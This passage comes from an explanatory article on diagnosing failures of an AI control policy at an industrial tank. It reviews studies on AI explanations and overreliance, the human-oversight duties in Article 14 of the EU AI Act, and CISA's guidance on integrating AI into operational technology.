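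These differences may depend partly on how easily people can check an explanation. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports an experiment with 286 people in which an AI gave advice about mazes and sometimes proposed a route through a wall. People followed the wrong advice less often when the explanation highlighted where the route crossed the wall. An assistant for the tank could make its mistakes easier to find by including numbers. If it writes that the pump has worn from 2 to 1.6 litres per minute per volt, a technician can see from the data sheet that 1.6 is correct for this pump.

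An assistant can also give correct advice with a wrong explanation. In Case A, it might recommend switching to the PI controller and wrongly explain that the level sensor has failed. The switch would restore the level, but the technician might then recalibrate a healthy sensor. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), 136 participants identified birds with help from an AI whose explanations were sometimes wrong. The wrong explanations affected how much people relied on the AI and how well they and the AI performed together. People's expertise also mattered, so a plant should test an assistant with its own technicians.

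### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets out how people must be able to oversee AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. A plant therefore first has to establish whether its policy belongs to that class. Under the consolidated text of July 2026, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers have to enable the people responsible for oversight to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

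- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it so that they can detect and address anomalies;
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override its output;
- stop it safely.

None of this explicitly requires anyone to find the cause of a failure. The word "address" comes closest, but a crew could arguably address an anomaly by switching to the fallback controller. The requirement about limitations may be more useful for diagnosis, because a plant could cite it when asking the vendor for the policy's training range.

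Article 14 does not apply yet. According to the *Article 14* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems under Annex III, which lists particular uses of AI, and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I, which lists product laws.

Government agencies from seven countries published more practical, voluntary guidance on 3 December 2025 in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Operational technology means the computers and devices that control physical equipment. The guidance lists the technician's problem, poor explainability, as a risk that makes errors harder to diagnose and lengthens recovery.

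CISA and its partners recommend several measures that would have helped at the tank. They say plants should log the AI's inputs and outputs with timestamps, and train staff to check its output against other sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. Plants should also set thresholds for returning to conventional control and make sure the system can revert to it. Vendors should tell plants about any sign that the AI can act wrongly. The agencies also recommend limiting the AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decisions, which is stricter than the arrangement at Yokkaichi, where the AI has direct control.

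The records and checks in the guidance help with diagnosis, but the guidance doesn't give a procedure for tracing a failure to its cause. It encourages plants to explore explainable AI, though CISA and its partners call it an open question whether such tools would be adequate for operational technology. They also say that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions there. An assistant that writes failure notes could still suggest tests, but a person would have to decide whether it was safe to leave the policy running.

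In Case A, a crew could fully carry out the oversight role set out in Article 14 and still not discover the pump mismatch. They would notice the low alarm, override the policy and let the PI controller refill the tank. If they then found no fault and switched the policy back on, the level would fall to 175 cm again.
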